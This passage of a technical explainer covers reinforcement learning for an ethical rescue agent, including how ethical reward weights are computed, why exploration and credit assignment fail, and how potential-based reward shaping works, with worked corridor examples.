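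The algorithm first computes the policies that are best for at least one positive value of w. It then selects those with the highest combined return from R_N and R_E, and finally searches for a weight at which these beat all the others in every state.

The example in the paper is a game in which rubbish blocks the agent's path. Reaching the goal earns 20 and every other step costs 1. Throwing the rubbish at another agent costs 10 in R_N, and pushing it into a bin earns 10 in R_E. Three policies survive the first step:

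| Policy | Return from R₀ | Return from R_N | Return from R_E | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Move it aside harmlessly | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Put it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

At exactly 0.7 the last two policies tie at 2.27, so the weight has to be slightly higher, for example 0.71. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained an agent in the resulting environment with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and the agent learned to use the bin.

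The returns in the table fit a discount factor of 0.7, with the agent reaching its goal on the fourth, fifth and sixth step respectively. If so, the threshold at the start is 2.1 − 2γ, and raising γ to 0.9 would lower it from 0.7 to 0.3, provided the candidates are still the same three policies. An ethical weight is therefore specific to a particular discount factor and isn't a general measure of how much civility is worth.

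Any larger weight also works, since it only widens the ethical policies' lead. Dargasz explains that the smallest is chosen to interfere with the agent's learning as little as possible.

### The state that needs the largest weight

Requiring the ethical policy to be optimal in every state raises the minimum weight R considerably. In the corridor, the most demanding state is next to the delivery tile. If delivery ends the episode, delivering returns 1 immediately. The person is seven steps away, so rescuing them first returns 0.531R, and the late delivery on step 15 adds 0.229. R must therefore exceed 0.771 / 0.531, about 1.45, compared with 1.09 from the start. If the episode continues after delivery, the agent can deliver first and still reach the person on step 9, and R must exceed about 7.6 to rule out this two-step detour.

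Dargasz found the same pattern when she applied the embedding to her bridge environment, with the parcel as the ordinary task, pushes as the normative part and rescues as the evaluative part. The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when it counted only episodes from the usual starting state, and 3.56 when it counted all states. The higher figure comes from a state in which the agent is about to deliver the parcel and has to turn back to rescue drowning people. A weight of 0.53 would be enough for an agent that always started in the usual state and followed the best policy from there, but an agent beside the delivery tile could get more reward by finishing the delivery and ending the episode.

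She trained the agent with a weight of 3.45, slightly below 3.56, so the guarantee didn't cover the most demanding state. The agent's perfect rescue record in the tests is only weak evidence that 3.45 was enough in every state, because the test episodes may rarely or never include that one.

The weight also changes from map to map. It was 1.95 for a map with a dangerous spot on the lower shore and 2.2 after Dargasz moved the spot to a bridge. In another pair of maps, moving a stationary person from the left bridge to the right one raised it from 1.95 to 2.49. An agent trained on the first map and tested with the dangerous spot on the bridge earned only 61 rescue rewards in 791 episodes with someone in the water. After she recalculated the weight, a newly trained agent earned 817 in 817. Because she changed the weight and retrained the agent together, it's unclear how much of the improvement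 came from the weight, and the old agent may have failed because it was walking to the wrong place.

Because the embedding is designed to maximize the discounted rescue return, it also rules out harmless delays. On Dargasz's map with the person who can't drown, the agent can take the shortest path to them or a slightly longer one that lets it deliver the parcel on the way. The agent trained with the ethical weight takes the shortest path. Dargasz thinks the detour would probably be morally permissible, and it would clearly make the robot more useful. A designer who agrees would have to change the evaluative reward, for instance by giving the same reward for any rescue before the deadline, because changing the weight would not make a delayed rescue count as ethical.

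### Limits of the embedding

The existence proof assumes that one policy can satisfy both moral rewards. On the bridge, this assumption fails if the only way to reach a drowning person in time is to push somebody else into the water. The algorithm would still select a policy, because it ranks policies by the sum of the two moral returns, but the selection would depend on how large the designer made the penalty and the reward.

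The method also requires a complete list of states. Even the small bridge environment has too many to write out by hand, so Dargasz estimated the list by repeatedly placing the agent and the people at random and then taking random actions. Her weights are correct only if this sample includes every state that affects them. If it missed a state that requires a larger weight than the one beside the delivery tile, the true weight would be higher than 3.56.

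Dargasz considers the method limited to deterministic environments because the computation assumes that each action leads to a single next state. Estimating the probabilities of several next states would, she argues, require much more computation and lose the formal guarantee. This seems to be a limit of the available code more than of the theory, since Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define returns as expectations and their proof sketch does not require deterministic transitions. In either case, the limit is a practical obstacle to using the method in a real rescue, where drowning times are uncertain.

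The first step takes most of the computing time. If n policies are each best for some weight, finding them takes on the order of n log n times as long as solving an ordinary single-reward problem. The last step then checks each of these policies in every state. On a 9 by 9 map with three bridges and four people, the calculation exceeded Dargasz's two-hour limit.

Mayoral-Macau (2025), in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, reports that an earlier study of agents gathering resources had to be scaled down to two agents on a map of 3 by 4 cells for the same reason. He is developing an approximate version that uses deep reinforcement learning. It first trains a reference policy that gives the moral objective complete priority, then searches for roughly the smallest weight at which agents learn to behave as ethically as the reference. He describes promising results with five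 agents that see only part of a full-sized map, but gives no figures.

The main advantage of calculating the weight exactly in advance is that it involves no learning agent. The approximation loses this advantage, because if agents fail to match the reference, the cause could be either the weight or the learning.

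## Checking whether the agent can learn to act

An agent may fail to learn to walk straight to the person even when that is the best policy. It may never complete a rescue during training and so have no reward to learn from, which is a failure of exploration. Or it may complete a few rescues without learning that its early steps led to them, which is a failure of credit assignment.

### Finding the first rescue

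Before the first reward, every action looks equally good, so the agent might as well move at random. Suppose the corridor is endless in both directions and the agent goes left or right with equal probability on each of ten steps. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of moves. We can count the sequences that reach a person six cells to the right by letting the agent keep walking after it gets there and looking at where it finishes.

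A sequence that finishes at the person's cell or beyond must have reached the person. Finishing exactly there takes eight moves right and two left, which can happen in 45 ways. The agent can finish two cells further on in 10 ways and four cells further on in 1, so 56 sequences finish at the person's cell or beyond. Other sequences reach the person but finish short of that cell. Swapping left and right in every move after the first arrival turns each of these into a sequence that finishes beyond the person, and the same swap turns it back. The two kinds are therefore equally numerous, so 10 + 1 = 11 sequences reach the person but finish short.

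Adding the two gives 67 sequences in 1,024, a chance of about 6.5%. The same count gives 12 in 1,024 for a person eight cells away and 1 in 1,024 for a person ten cells away. On average, the first rescue takes about 15 episodes at distance 6, 85 at distance 8 and 1,024 at distance 10. If the agent can also stand still and picks each of the three actions equally often, its chance at distance 6 falls to about 2%.

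The deadline is the main reason the agent rarely succeeds from far away. Each step in the wrong direction wastes two steps, because the agent has to undo it. With ten steps, an agent six cells away can make two such mistakes and still arrive in time, an agent eight cells away can make one, and an agent ten cells away can't make any. Moving the deadline from step 10 to step 100 would raise the chance of success at distance 10 from 0.1% to about 32%. But the episode ends at the deadline and the agent returns to the start, losing any progress.

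A deadline that grows in proportion to the distance doesn't solve this. Doubling both, to 12 cells in 20 steps, lowers the chance from 6.5% to 0.7%, and doubling them again lowers it to about 0.01%.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a "deep-sea" grid of N by N cells. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row per step, moving one column left or right. It can open a chest in the bottom right corner only if it moves right on all N steps. An agent that moves at random does this with probability (1/2)ᴺ, as in a corridor whose deadline equals its length. At N = 50, it would take about 10¹⁵ episodes on average to open the chest once.

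### How value travels back from the rescue

Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the action value for every state s and action a. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, a number from 0 to 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. The method is called one-step Q-learning because the target combines only one observed reward with the table's estimate of later rewards.

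Suppose that all estimates start at 0, α is 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent walks straight to the person in every episode. In the first episode, the first five moves earn no reward and lead to states where every estimate is 0, so their estimates stay at 0. Only the last move's estimate changes, to 1. In the second episode, the move from two cells away leads to a state now worth 1, so its estimate becomes 0.9. In the third, the estimate for the move from three cells away becomes 0.81. The estimate for the first move stays at 0 until the sixth episode, when it becomes 0.590.

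Six is the minimum here. The number of steps left is part of the state, so the agent can't visit a state twice in one episode, and value moves back by at most one step per episode. Rescues that take different numbers of steps also pass through different states. An agent that arrives on step 8 was one cell away with three steps left, while one that arrives on step 6 was there with five left. A table stores separate values for these two states, so learning about one doesn't directly change the other. A neural network can carry an estimate over between them, which often helps but can also spread mistakes.

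A smaller learning rate slows the process further. With α at 0.5, the first move's estimated value is only 0.009 after six direct rescues, compared with its true value of 0.590.

### Learning to stand still before the first success

Now suppose each move carries a penalty of 0.05 while standing still carries none. Acting is still the best policy, but as in the mountain car task, an agent that hasn't succeeded yet has seen only the penalties. With α at 1, the first time it tries a move from a cell, that move's estimate drops to −0.05, while the estimate for standing still stays at 0. After the agent has tried each move once, standing still has the highest estimate in that cell.

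Many agents explore with an ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. If ε is 0.1 and the agent prefers to stand still everywhere, it moves towards the person on only one step in 30 on average. Its chance of reaching someone six cells away by the deadline is then about 1 in 4.4 million, compared with 1 in 50 when it chose among the three actions at random. The penalty has made a first rescue tens of thousands of times less likely, even though the best policy hasn't changed.

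In the deep-sea grid, each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, so the whole journey carries a penalty of 0.01 for a treasure worth 1. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) explains that even this small penalty makes moving left look optimal everywhere until the agent finds the treasure.

Osband and colleagues use the grid to compare ways of exploring. The chest is equally likely to hold a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and the agent has to learn which action moves it right in each cell. The chest's average value is zero, so an agent that always follows its best guess avoids the penalty for moving toward it and may never learn. If the agent also takes random actions, its learning time grows like 2ᴺ. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise learns within N episodes. A fourth agent draws one plausible set of values at random before each episode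 and follows it throughout, and its expected learning time is at most 2N episodes. The last two agents can choose an action for what it may allow them to learn several steps later, which Osband and colleagues call *deep exploration*.

Experiments with randomised methods have given less clear results. In *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019), an algorithm of the type Osband and colleagues propose settled on always moving left in larger versions of a variant of the grid. In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) also found that a related sampling method scaled poorly on the deep-sea grid, although most of the methods they tested could solve its deterministic version.

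Ma and Lee's own task, LazyChain, is closer to the corridor because doing nothing carries no penalty. The agent starts in the middle of a chain, N cells from either end. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the final move, which gives N − 1 at the left end and 2N − 1 at the right end. Without discounting, going left returns 0, the same as doing nothing, while going right returns N. Their algorithm, EUBRL, gives an action's estimated reward less weight while the agent is uncertain about that action, and rewards the uncertainty instead. This probably helps because the early estimates consist mostly of penalties for moving. Over 20 random seeds, EUBRL solved the task more reliably and in fewer steps than the other methods. However, it keeps an explicit model of the environment and plans with it, which is much easier in a chain than in a realistic rescue.

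Bad luck can teach the agent to stand still, just as a movement penalty can, even when the agent starts next to the person. Suppose the agent is one step away, moving carries a penalty of 0.05, and the attempt has a 30% chance of earning a reward of 1, so trying is worth 0.25 on average. 70% of agents will still fail on their first attempt, and those that always take the action with the highest estimated value will then stand still permanently. Such an agent corrects its overestimates because it keeps trying those actions, but it never corrects this underestimate because it has stopped trying to move.

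### Subgoals that earn nothing

A rescue may also require another step first, such as fetching a rope or unlocking a gate. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* studies steps like these. It defines a bottleneck as a smallest set of transitions that separates the starting states from the goal, so every successful episode must use one of them. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its transitions earns more than the base reward. A locked gate on the only path to the water fits this definition when only the finished rescue earns a reward.

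The paper supports its claim that sparsity alone is a poor guide to difficulty with a small grid of 101 transitions, three of which lead to the goal and earn a reward. Removing up to four unrewarded transitions raises the rewarded share from 2.97% to as much as 3.09%, but a randomly moving agent then reaches the goal less often because it has lost useful routes.

The main experiments use a cooperative gridworld with lasers. An agent can block a laser of its own colour so that the others can pass, but it dies if it enters a beam of another colour. Each agent receives a reward of 1 for collecting a gem or reaching an exit, and −1 for dying, which also ends the episode. Crossing a laser gives no reward, although the agents can't finish without doing so. On a map with four agents and three lasers, Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms for 4 million steps each, with 16 random seeds. Three,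 VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, are general methods for teams of agents. The other two, HAVEN and MASER, search for useful subgoals automatically.

Neither subgoal method, HAVEN or MASER, did better than VDN, which earlier work had already found unable to complete the map. When the experimenters added a reward for each agent's first crossing of each laser, all five algorithms learned to bring every agent to an exit. The added reward used potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, so the right behaviour was already optimal under the original reward. HAVEN and MASER probably failed because both identify subgoals from estimated returns, and a crossing that never leads to a reward doesn't stand out in those estimates.

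A second experiment measured the effect of delay. On a smaller map with two lasers, VDN agents trained for 300,000 steps with 30 seeds and received the crossing reward 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 steps after the crossing. The total number of rewards was the same for every delay. Final policies were better when the reward came sooner, and agents with no crossing reward learned much more slowly than those that received it immediately. The agents could see how long ago each crossing had taken place, so missing information doesn't explain the difference. The result fits the account of Q-learning above, in which value has to travel back one more step for each step of delay.

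These tasks require teamwork and involve fatal lasers, so some of the difficulty may come from coordination and from agents learning to avoid the lasers. A single rescuer might do better. The delay experiment still suggests that designers should check how many steps separate each necessary subgoal from the next reward, as well as how rare rewards are.

### Collapse after repeated penalties

An agent can also get stuck after many bad outcomes. Shahid (2026), in *The Agency Circuit*, calls this policy collapse and compares it to learned helplessness, in which animals stop trying to escape shocks they can't control. The environment is a 20 by 20 grid with a penalised 5 by 5 area, called the trap, in the middle. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −1 for walking into a wall and −0.01 for other steps. The reward for each step in the trap is −0.1 in the paper's text but −2.0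 in its figure of the environment. An episode lasts at most 500 steps.

Shahid compared three agents over 10 runs. Two of them were a DQN, a form of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network, and the same DQN with a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent when its predictions about the environment are wrong. Both reached the goal in close to 0% of episodes and, once in the trap, stayed there for nearly the whole episode. The curiosity bonus probably faded because the trap was easy to predict.

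Her own agent adds a monitor to the DQN. A recurrent network uses the last 50 steps to predict how bad the next 20 will be. The monitor replaces the agent's choice with a move in a random direction when the prediction exceeds a threshold, the agent is in the trap, and the monitor hasn't acted recently. This agent learned to escape and reached the goal in a high proportion of episodes.

The result supports the mechanism less than it may seem to. Shahid gives the monitor the location of the trap, which neither of the other agents receives. The intervention is a random move, and she doesn't compare it with a DQN that makes extra random moves in the trap without any measure of helplessness, which might do as well. She also tested the trained agents on a trap where every action sends them back to the start, and hers still did well. A random move can't get an agent past that trap, so her agent's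 success there must have another cause, perhaps the route it had learned.

The environment also differs from a safety intervention task. The agent has no action for standing still, so its "inaction" is a repetitive movement, and no harm approaches while it is stuck. Leaving the trap would reduce the penalty immediately, even if the agent never found the goal, so the failure of the two baselines is hard to explain as a reasonable response to punishment. Inaccurate value estimates seem more likely. In the corridor where movement is penalized, standing still avoids the penalty, so an agent could collapse into inaction there even with accurate value estimates.

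### Making the first rescue more likely

Some remedies change what the agent experiences during training without changing the task reward. The simplest is to start episodes closer to the person. For each position on the direct route, the table gives the chance that random left and right moves lead to a rescue within the steps an agent would have left after walking there from the start.

| Steps to the person | Steps left | Chance of a rescue |
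|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 69% |
| 2 | 6 | 45% |
| 3 | 7 | 29% |
| 4 | 8 | 18% |
| 5 | 9 | 11% |
| 6 | 10 | 6.5% |

Choosing among these six starting positions at random raises the average chance from 6.5% to about 30%. Moving the start back gradually works better still in a long corridor. Once the agent has learned what to do from one cell away, it needs only one lucky move from two cells away, then one from three, and so on. This mainly helps with exploration, but also with credit assignment, because each new step leads directly to a state whose value the agent has already learned.

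Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe one such method, a reverse curriculum, in which training begins near the solution. Florensa and colleagues tested it in 2017 on a simulated robot arm that had to put a ring on a peg or turn a key in a lock and earned a reward only for finishing. A standard algorithm made almost no progress on either task, but its success rate rose sharply with the reverse curriculum.

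The method needs a simulator that can start an episode in any state. It also needs movements that the agent can reverse, because it finds new starting positions by exploring outwards from the goal. If the rescuer has to jump off a pier, exploration from the water will never lead back to the pier. Time can't be reversed either, so the designer has to set the number of remaining steps by hand. If the agent always has ten steps remaining when it practises beside the person, it learns about a situation that never occurs in the real task.

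Language-model training has had the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0 for 156 training steps. The algorithm learned by comparing the rewards of several attempts at the same problem, and it could learn nothing because every attempt had failed. The remedy was an easier task, a curriculum, and a check before training that some attempts would succeed. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a graph-search task. Methods with denser rewards, incentives for diversity or better credit assignment all failed if the model never produced a correct answer at the start. Adding easier problems worked without any change to the algorithm. Their results come from one task and a very different kind of agent, but the same check can be done for a rescue by running the untrained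 agent for a few thousand episodes and counting how often it succeeds, which takes little compute.

Demonstrations also address exploration, since the agent no longer has to find the first rescue itself. In a small environment, the designer can record them with a hand-written rescue policy. *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* uses a similar hint in its grid, where a policy that always moves right takes control for part of each training run. But a demonstration covers only the states that the demonstrator visits. If the agent leaves the recorded route, or meets someone with less time left than in the demonstration, it still has to explore.

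An exploration bonus instead gives the agent a temporary reward for trying unfamiliar things. One method in Ma and Lee's comparison adds 1/√n to the reward for an action, where n is the number of times the agent has tried it in that state. This bonus exceeds a movement penalty of 0.05 for the first 399 tries, so the agent has a reason to keep moving before its first rescue. It barely helps with credit assignment, because the value of the rescue still has to propagate back to the starting state. A bonus that doesn't fade can also change which policy is best.

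Some bonuses also cause inactivity. In *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) explain how an agent rewarded for surprise may stop in front of a television and keep switching to random channels, because it can never predict the next picture. A lifeguard robot might watch the waves for the same reason. Their alternative gives a bonus only for observations that differ enough from those in the agent's memory of the current episode, so channels it has already seen stop earning a bonus. Catacora Ocana and colleagues report that this version also fails if the television shows a long enough sequence of new pictures.

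An agent given a surprise-based bonus learned to reach the goal of a seven-room maze in nearly every episode. When each action had a 25% chance of repeating the previous move instead, the agent never reached the goal in 40,000 episodes and hardly left the first room. Dangerous states cause another problem because an agent that dies can't collect any more bonuses. It may therefore walk to the edge of the danger and wait there, which would be a problem for a robot that has to enter deep water.

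### Learning more from each rescue

Other remedies address credit assignment and need at least one success. A *multi-step return* replaces the one-step target with several real rewards followed by an estimate. With three steps, the first direct rescue in the corridor updates the last three moves, and the second updates the first three. With six steps, a single rescue updates all six. However, the return also gives credit to mistakes along the way. If the agent steps away from the person before walking straight there, it arrives on step 8, and the step in the wrong direction receives a value of 0.478. The value estimates won't show that this step was a mistake until the agent has tried the alternative.

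*Experience replay* stores past steps and reuses them for training. If the agent replays a direct rescue backwards, value reaches the start in one pass. Ordinary replay picks steps at random, which helps less when successes are rare. At distance 10, random exploration yields about one rewarded step in 10,000, so with batches of 32 steps, only about one batch in 320 would contain a rewarded step. Prioritised replay picks steps with large prediction errors more often, and Catacora Ocana and colleagues also mention self-imitation, in which the agent copies its own profitable episodes. Both can help the agent keep learning from a rare rescue when most attempts fail. But if the designer keeps only the successes, an attempt that works 30% of the time will look as if it always works.

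*Return redistribution* moves the reward itself to earlier steps. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a recurrent network to predict an episode's total reward from the steps so far, then rewards the agent for each change in the prediction. In the corridor, with random behaviour and no discounting, an accurate prediction would equal the chance of a rescue in the table above. The first step towards the person raises it from 6.5% to 10.9%, which earns 0.044 immediately. A first step away loses the same amount. The agent can then learn from each step without waiting for the value of a rescue to spread back to earlier states.

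However, the network has to learn from episodes with different outcomes. If every episode ends in a drowning, it predicts 0 throughout and has nothing to redistribute. Align-RUDDER, a later version from 2020, avoids this problem by starting from a few demonstrations. It lines them up to find the events they have in common and rewards the agent for reaching those events in the same order.

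## Adding intermediate rewards that keep the best policy unchanged

RUDDER has to learn from past episodes that a step towards the person is progress. The designer of the corridor already knows this and can reward such steps directly. *Reward shaping* means adding rewards to the original one to guide learning. Its simplest form, a bonus for every step in the right direction, can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

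Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns every state a number, its *potential* Φ, which should be higher in more promising states. On each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever values Φ takes. They also showed that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. The reward for crossing lasers in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* had this form.

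### Why the best policy stays the same

Suppose an episode takes three steps, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. After discounting, the shaping rewards are:

- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The positive term on each line cancels the negative term on the next, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For an episode of T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of 0, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever happened in between.

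The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including the order of the bad ones. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) states the result for random starting states, where the change in return is the average of −Φ(s₀). Randomness in the environment makes no difference, because the terms cancel within every episode.

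The same argument works from any state. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by Φ(s), so the best action there stays the same.

### The conditions

The γ in the formula has to be the one used in training. Suppose the designer leaves it out and adds the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, with a potential that rises by 1 for each cell closer to the person. A step forward then adds 1 and a step back subtracts 1, but the agent multiplies the later reward by a discount factor of 0.9. Going forward and then back gives a net gain of 0.1, and the agent can repeat it.

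Φ must also depend only on the state, so the state has to include everything the designer uses to calculate Φ. If γ is 1, the agent must be certain to reach an end state eventually.

Every terminal state needs a potential of 0, which is the condition designers most easily overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this doesn't help because the same imbalance can arise between the states just before the end.

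In a rescue task, drowning is also a terminal state if it ends the episode. Suppose the potential in the corridor is 10 minus the distance to the person, and the designer sets it to 0 after a rescue but forgets to after a drowning. An agent that walks up to the person and waits beside them until they drown finishes with a potential of 9, so its return is 0.9¹⁰ × 9 − 4 = −0.862. A rescue on step 6 returns only 0.590 − 4 = −3.410, so the best policy is now to wait beside the person and let them drown.

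Researchers disagree about which potential to use when an episode ends only because training has a time limit. Grześ requires 0, as for other endings. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, keep the usual potential. This shifts the return by at most 4% of the largest potential, because their limit is 324 steps and their γ is 0.99. In the corridor, the corresponding figure is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, which is too large to ignore. The usual potential makes sense if the time limit only interrupts data collection and the learner adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. After a drowning there are no later rewards to estimate, so its potential should be 0.

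### Two potentials for the corridor

Let d be the number of steps to the person. An obvious potential is Φ = −d, which rises as the agent gets closer. At a distance of 6, a step closer earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−5) + 6 = 1.5. Another potential, Φ = 10 − d, ranks the cells in the same order, but the same step earns 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5. The table gives the shaping rewards for every possible outcome of a step that starts six cells away.

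| What happens | Φ = −d | Φ = 10 − d |
|---|---|---|
| The agent moves closer | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The agent stands still | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| The agent moves away | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| The person drowns and the episode ends | 6 | −4 |

With Φ = −d, an idle agent and one that rescues the person earn the same total shaping reward after discounting, even though the agent is rewarded for standing still and gets a large reward when the person drowns. The idle agent earns 0.6 on each of the first nine steps and 6 on the tenth, when the person drowns, for a discounted total of 3.675 + 2.325 = 6. An agent that walks straight to the person earns 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which also add up to 6 after discounting. The rescuer also gets the completion reward, which raises its return to 6.590.

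With Φ = 10 − d, each agent's discounted shaping rewards add up to −4. The idle agent loses 0.4 on each of the first nine steps and 4 on the tenth. The rescuer gains a little on each of its first five steps and loses 9 on the last, when the potential drops from 9 to 0. With shaping included, the idle agent's return is −4 and the rescuer's is −3.410. The rescuer's return is 0.590 higher, the same difference as without shaping.

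The two potentials affect learning very differently. If Φ is −d, a Q-learning agent can get stuck standing still if its estimates all start at 0 and it always picks the action with the highest estimate. If it happens to stand still throughout its first episode, the estimates for standing still become positive, so it stands still in later episodes and the estimates eventually settle at 6. Walking to the person would be worth 6.590, but the agent never learns this unless it also explores at random. If Φ is 10 − d, the estimate for standing still becomes negative after one attempt, so the agent tries another action the next time.

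But Φ = 10 − d causes a problem at the other end of the corridor, where the step that completes the rescue earns 1 − 9 = −8. After its first rescue, the agent will therefore avoid that step until its estimates for the alternatives have also fallen to about −8.

### Constant shifts

The potentials −d and 10 − d differ only by the constant 10. Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state lowers the reward for an ordinary step by c(1 − γ) and the reward for a final step by c. With c = 10, the reward falls by 1 for ordinary steps and by 10 for final steps.

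*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why the constant matters to a learner. A Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). In the corridor, using Φ = −d is equivalent to starting an unshaped agent with an estimate of −6 for every action six cells away. The first action it tries turns out better than that, so it keeps choosing that action. Using Φ = 10 − d is equivalent to starting with estimates of 4 for every action six cells away and 9 for every action beside the person. Every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent tries all of them, including the alternatives to pulling the person out.

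Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a rule for choosing the constant. If the estimates start at 0, a step that raises the potential should earn more than 0 in total, and any other ordinary step should earn less. Reaching the goal should earn more than 0 and ending anywhere else less than 0, so the potential has to lie between 0 and the goal reward. Neither potential in the table does this. Multiplying the better of them by 0.09 gives Φ = 0.09(10 − d), which stays below 1:

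- moving closer from six cells away earns 0.045;
- standing still there costs 0.036;
- completing the rescue earns 1 − 0.81 = 0.19;
- a drowning when the agent is six cells away costs 0.36.

All four now have the sign that a designer would want, at least within ten cells of the person.

Müller and Kudenko first tested their rule on a grid where the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one within 250 steps. They based the potential on the true distance to the goal, which gave every agent a perfect guide. They trained Q-learning agents with initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1 and with different constants, running each combination five times. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, agents whose constant matched their initial estimate learned the best route within 250,000 steps. The others did not, although their best policy was the same.

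The rule worked less well when the reward was −1 per step. The matching constant now made the potentials strongly negative, so the agent earned a large reward for ending the episode anywhere, just as it earns 6 for a drowning when Φ is −d. In some runs, the agent moved back and forth around a state where training had once happened to cut off an episode. In each run, the agent either learned very quickly or didn't learn at all in the time available.

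They also tried neural networks on mountain car, with a reward of −1 per step and a potential based on the car's speed. Only two of the constants they tested led to reliable success. The better one added 1 to the reward for every ordinary step, which cancelled the −1.

The length of a step also matters. If Φ is 10 − d and the agent moves only half a cell at a time, a step towards the goal from three cells away earns 0.9 × 7.5 − 7 = −0.25, because the potential rises by 0.5 but discounting removes 0.75. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, so that even small improvements earn a positive reward.

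### Building a potential for a rescue

The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. In the corridor it is 0.9^(d−1) wherever a rescue is still possible and 0 elsewhere. A step in the right direction then earns exactly 0 in total, and any mistake immediately earns a negative reward. From six cells away with time to spare, standing still earns −0.059 and moving away earns −0.112. Anyone who can calculate this potential has already solved the task, so in practice the designer needs a rough estimate. In an example from Klassen's slides, moves on a grid succeed 80% of the time. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is roughly the expected number of steps, and the potential is the negative of that number.

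**Walls.** Φ should use the distance the agent has to walk. Suppose the person is two cells away behind a fence, and the only gate is three cells to the side, so the walk takes eight steps. If Φ is minus the straight-line distance, the agent earns 0.2 for standing still at the fence and −0.012 for the first step towards the gate, because that step increases the straight-line distance from 2 to 2.236. If Φ is minus the walking distance, the agent earns 0.8 for standing still and 1.7 for the step towards the gate. A breadth-first search finds the walking distance for every cell by spreading outwards from the person one step at a time, going around obstacles.

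A potential based on distance alone ignores the deadline, so it gives the same value to an agent with plenty of time and one that is already too late. The corridor's state includes the number of steps left, so the potential can depend on it too. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that a fixed potential over an enlarged state has the same guarantee as any other. The ideal potential above already depends on the steps left. From six cells away, the penalty for standing still is 0.059 with ten steps left, but 0.590 with six, because waiting then makes the rescue impossible. The agent is penalised on the step where it makes the fatal mistake instead of several steps later.

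A simulator can calculate such a potential even if the agent can't see the deadline, as on Dargasz's bridge. The cancellation in the proof depends on the true state, so the best policy available to the agent stays the same.

Klassen's slides also describe a grid where the agent must collect four numbered flags before going to the goal. The state records the flags it has collected, and the potential rises with their number. The potential is harder to choose when the agent must rescue several people from the water, because they have no fixed order. If the potential is minus the distance to the nearest person, it falls when that person is rescued, because the next person is farther away. If it is minus the sum of all the distances, it stays the same whether an agent between two people goes left, goes right or stands still.

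A better method is to compare the possible rescue orders and drop those that miss a deadline. In the earlier example, one person is four steps to the left and another is two steps to the right, and only going left first saves both. With a reward of 1 for each rescue, that order returns 1.116. After one step to the right, the agent can save only one of them, and its best return from there is 1. If these returns serve as the potential, a first step to the left earns 0 and a first step to the right earns 0.9 × 1 − 1.116 = −0.216. The agent therefore gets a penalty on step 1 for a death that would happen on step 6. The number of orders grows quickly, from 2 for two people to 24 for four, but a simulator can easily compare 24.

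### Navigation with a limited view

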